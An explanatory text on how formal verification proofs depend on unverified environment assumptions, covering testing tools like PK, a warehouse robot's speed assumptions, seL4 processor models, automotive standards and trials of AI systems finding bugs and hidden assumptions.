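Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK to test the unverified parts of verified distributed systems that the proofs rely on. Three of its programs call Verdi's shim layer directly, without the verified code. They check that messages arrive intact, both between servers and between servers and clients, and that the log survives a crash. PK also includes a *fuzzer*, a program that automatically creates unusual conditions. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and returns unexpected errors, all of which the operating system permits.

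To test a specification, PK disables randomly chosen pieces of the program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. PK took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to expose the gap in IronFleet's specification, depending on which function it altered. A developer has to choose which functions PK alters. PK also checks that the verifier reports failure on tasks that should fail.

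The PK toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues had found, including 10 of the 11 in shim layers. Its success rate on new bugs could be much lower, because they designed it around those 16 bugs after finding them by reading code and testing. To measure that rate, someone would have to run PK on verified systems that its designers had never examined.

The three bugs it missed were a server that ran out of stack memory, a verifier that reported success after a user interrupted it, and an assertion that was always true. Fonseca and colleagues suggest monitoring how much memory verified code uses and comparing that with what the developers expect.

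A test can leave out the same behaviour as the proof. Programmers often test code by replacing the environment with mock functions, which return prepared answers. *Mizzle* (2026) warns that mocks may not show every behaviour of the real environment, so tests that use them can miss bugs. Its method describes the environment with a logical axiom that can include every permitted behaviour. In the warehouse, a test with a dummy that moves at up to 2 m/s would confirm the robot's braking calculation, but not the assumption about how fast people move.

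### Evidence for a walking speed

Engineers can test the model more directly by replaying recorded behaviour and checking whether the model allows it, much as ModelPlex checks behaviour while a system is running. A recording of one person moving at 2.4 m/s shows that the model with a 2 m/s limit is underinclusive. Recordings can't refute an overinclusive model in the same way. If nobody in them exceeds 3 m/s, a limit of 8 m/s looks excessive, but someone may still move faster than 3 m/s in the future.

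Suppose cameras record 10,000 walks through the aisle and nobody exceeds 2 m/s. By the earlier calculation for unseen events, up to 0.037% of walks could be faster. With 500 walks a day, that limit allows about one faster walk every five days. To bring the limit down to one a year, the cameras would have to record for 3.7 years without capturing a faster walk.

The recordings must also represent the conditions the robot will work in. People may run during a fire alarm or at the end of a shift, and they may behave differently once they are used to the robot. If the warehouse bans running, the recordings show whether people obey the rule.

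A limit of 8 m/s needs different evidence. The fastest sprinters exceed it, so the engineers would have to show that nobody can reach it in this building. They could ask fast runners to sprint along the aisle in work boots and add a margin to the highest speed they record. This is quicker than collecting years of recordings because the engineers look for the extreme case directly, but the resulting limit may leave the robot unable to work.

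A more detailed model may avoid both problems. Suppose gates at the ends of the aisle force people to enter at no more than 2 m/s, and sprint tests show that nobody there can accelerate faster than 3 m/s². Somebody who starts to run just as the robot brakes can then cover 6.4 m in 1.5 s, so the robot needs 7.5 m of clearance. It can move when the only other person is near the far end of the aisle. The scanner would also have to measure people's speeds so the robot could brake earlier for anyone already running. The proof now depends on the gates, the scanner and the sprint tests instead of the assumption that nobody ever runs.

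### Comparing two models

After Anna Lyons found the missing processor state, the seL4 team wanted to know whether its model had left out anything else. According to Murray and van Oorschot, work began within months on a proof about a different model of the ARM processor, which Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen had built and tested extensively against real chips. The seL4 model contained only the state that the kernel used, whereas Fox and Myreen had set out to describe the processor's instructions regardless of which kernel ran on it.

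The team proved that programs couldn't read or change data in ways they shouldn't. If the kernel had failed to clear any other state that programs could use, the failure should have shown up as a gap in the proof. Murray and van Oorschot think a careful manual review might also have found any such state, but that the proof gave more confidence that nothing was missing. The team later connected the result to its model of the kernel, but had not published that work by 2018.

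Comparing the models could reveal only state that Fox and Myreen had included. Their model has gaps, such as using a single constant for every UNKNOWN result. It also treats behaviour the manual calls "UNPREDICTABLE" as an error, so it doesn't describe what a real chip does in those cases. The original seL4 proof ignored timing, and so did a related proof by other researchers that used a model derived from Fox and Myreen's. Two models can agree because both omit the same thing, so agreement is better evidence when different people built the models from different sources.

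### What driving standards require

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that an automated vehicle's safety model must consider. For each type of situation, such as following another car, it identifies quantities that need a limit, such as how hard the car in front may brake. It doesn't prescribe the values, so developers have to justify those separately. Calculations by Koopman and colleagues showed that developers who consider the same assumption can arrive at very different following distances.

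ISO 21448 covers harm from road vehicles that occurs even though no component has failed, because the design can't handle a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios through design changes and tests, and they search for unknown ones, for instance by driving on real roads. They continue to monitor the vehicles after release. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is weaker than requiring a complete list of scenarios.

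Under this scheme, pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk were a known hazard for Uber before the crash in Tempe, but Uber's model didn't allow for them. A record of known scenarios therefore helps only if somebody checks the model against it.

### Assumptions that the system can check itself

In *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019), Sanjit Seshia proposed having an algorithm derive assumptions about the environment from the system and its specification. Engineers usually describe the environment themselves before they verify the controller. The system must work correctly whenever the derived assumptions hold, and it must be able to monitor them efficiently while it runs. Seshia described a solution for a simplified version of the problem, in which a planner works from requirements written in temporal logic.

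For a robot with 5 m of clearance, such an algorithm might derive the condition that nobody approaches faster than 2.58 m/s. A scanner that measures speed could check this for everyone in its field of view. It couldn't detect someone standing behind a shelf, so the algorithm would have to replace the assumption that nobody is there with an observable condition, such as a signal that the aisle is empty and its gates are locked.

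These assumptions, like those that Chatterjee and colleagues compute, come from what the controller needs. Because the system is required to monitor them, it can detect when one fails. But as with ModelPlex, the warning may come too late, and the monitor still relies on the sensors working as the sensor model describes.

### AI systems that search for assumptions

People are slow at checking thousands of lines of definitions for one misleading constant, and AI systems may be able to do much of this work. Recent trials have mostly measured how well AI systems find bugs or write proofs, but some results are also relevant to hidden assumptions.

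*FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which language models write specifications for the functions in a large program and reason about whether the code meets them. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in four systems, three of which developers had already tested well. It normally writes specifications by starting from the program as a whole and working down to each function. This method found 339 bugs in one of the four systems, a compiler called CCC, while a version that wrote each specification only from the function's own code found 57. A likely reason is that a specification written this way repeats the code's own assumptions.

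AI systems can also leave assumptions out. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), older language models translated written requirements into formal properties. They omitted an assumption in two of the 58 translations and misunderstood the requirement in two others. A property that lacks an assumption must hold in more situations than intended, so the omission makes the environment model too broad and may cause a proof to fail.

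False alarms are a problem for any automatic search, because people have to examine each one. *Mizzle* proposes that language models write machine-checked proofs that a program is *incorrect*, and it reports bugs certified this way in the unmodified source code of Saturn, an OCaml library. Such a proof shows that the bug can occur, provided that the axioms describing the environment don't allow behaviour that is impossible in reality.

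Testing lean-zip exposed a false assumption, that Lean's runtime was correct. According to kirancodes.me, a Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering six ways of feeding data to the program. The agent didn't know about the proofs, so it had no reason to concentrate on their assumptions. A similar trial could give an agent the list of assumptions and measure whether it finds more false ones.

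AI agents can also reduce what people have to trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that agents built verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers, without human code review. The setup treats every agent, solver and translation as untrusted by default, protects the specifications from changes, and documents the remaining assumptions. For the programs tested, users of the verification tool Verus no longer had to trust the widely used solver z3, but they still had to trust the specifications, the compilers, a few parsers and the kernels that check the proofs.

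These trials involved software, where a test can often reproduce a suspected failure within seconds. None of them measured how well an AI system can find behaviour missing from a model of a warehouse or a road. Researchers could test this by deleting known assumptions from well-documented models and counting how many the system recovers. They would also need to count the impossible behaviours it suggests, since adding every suggestion to a robot's model could leave the robot unable to move.
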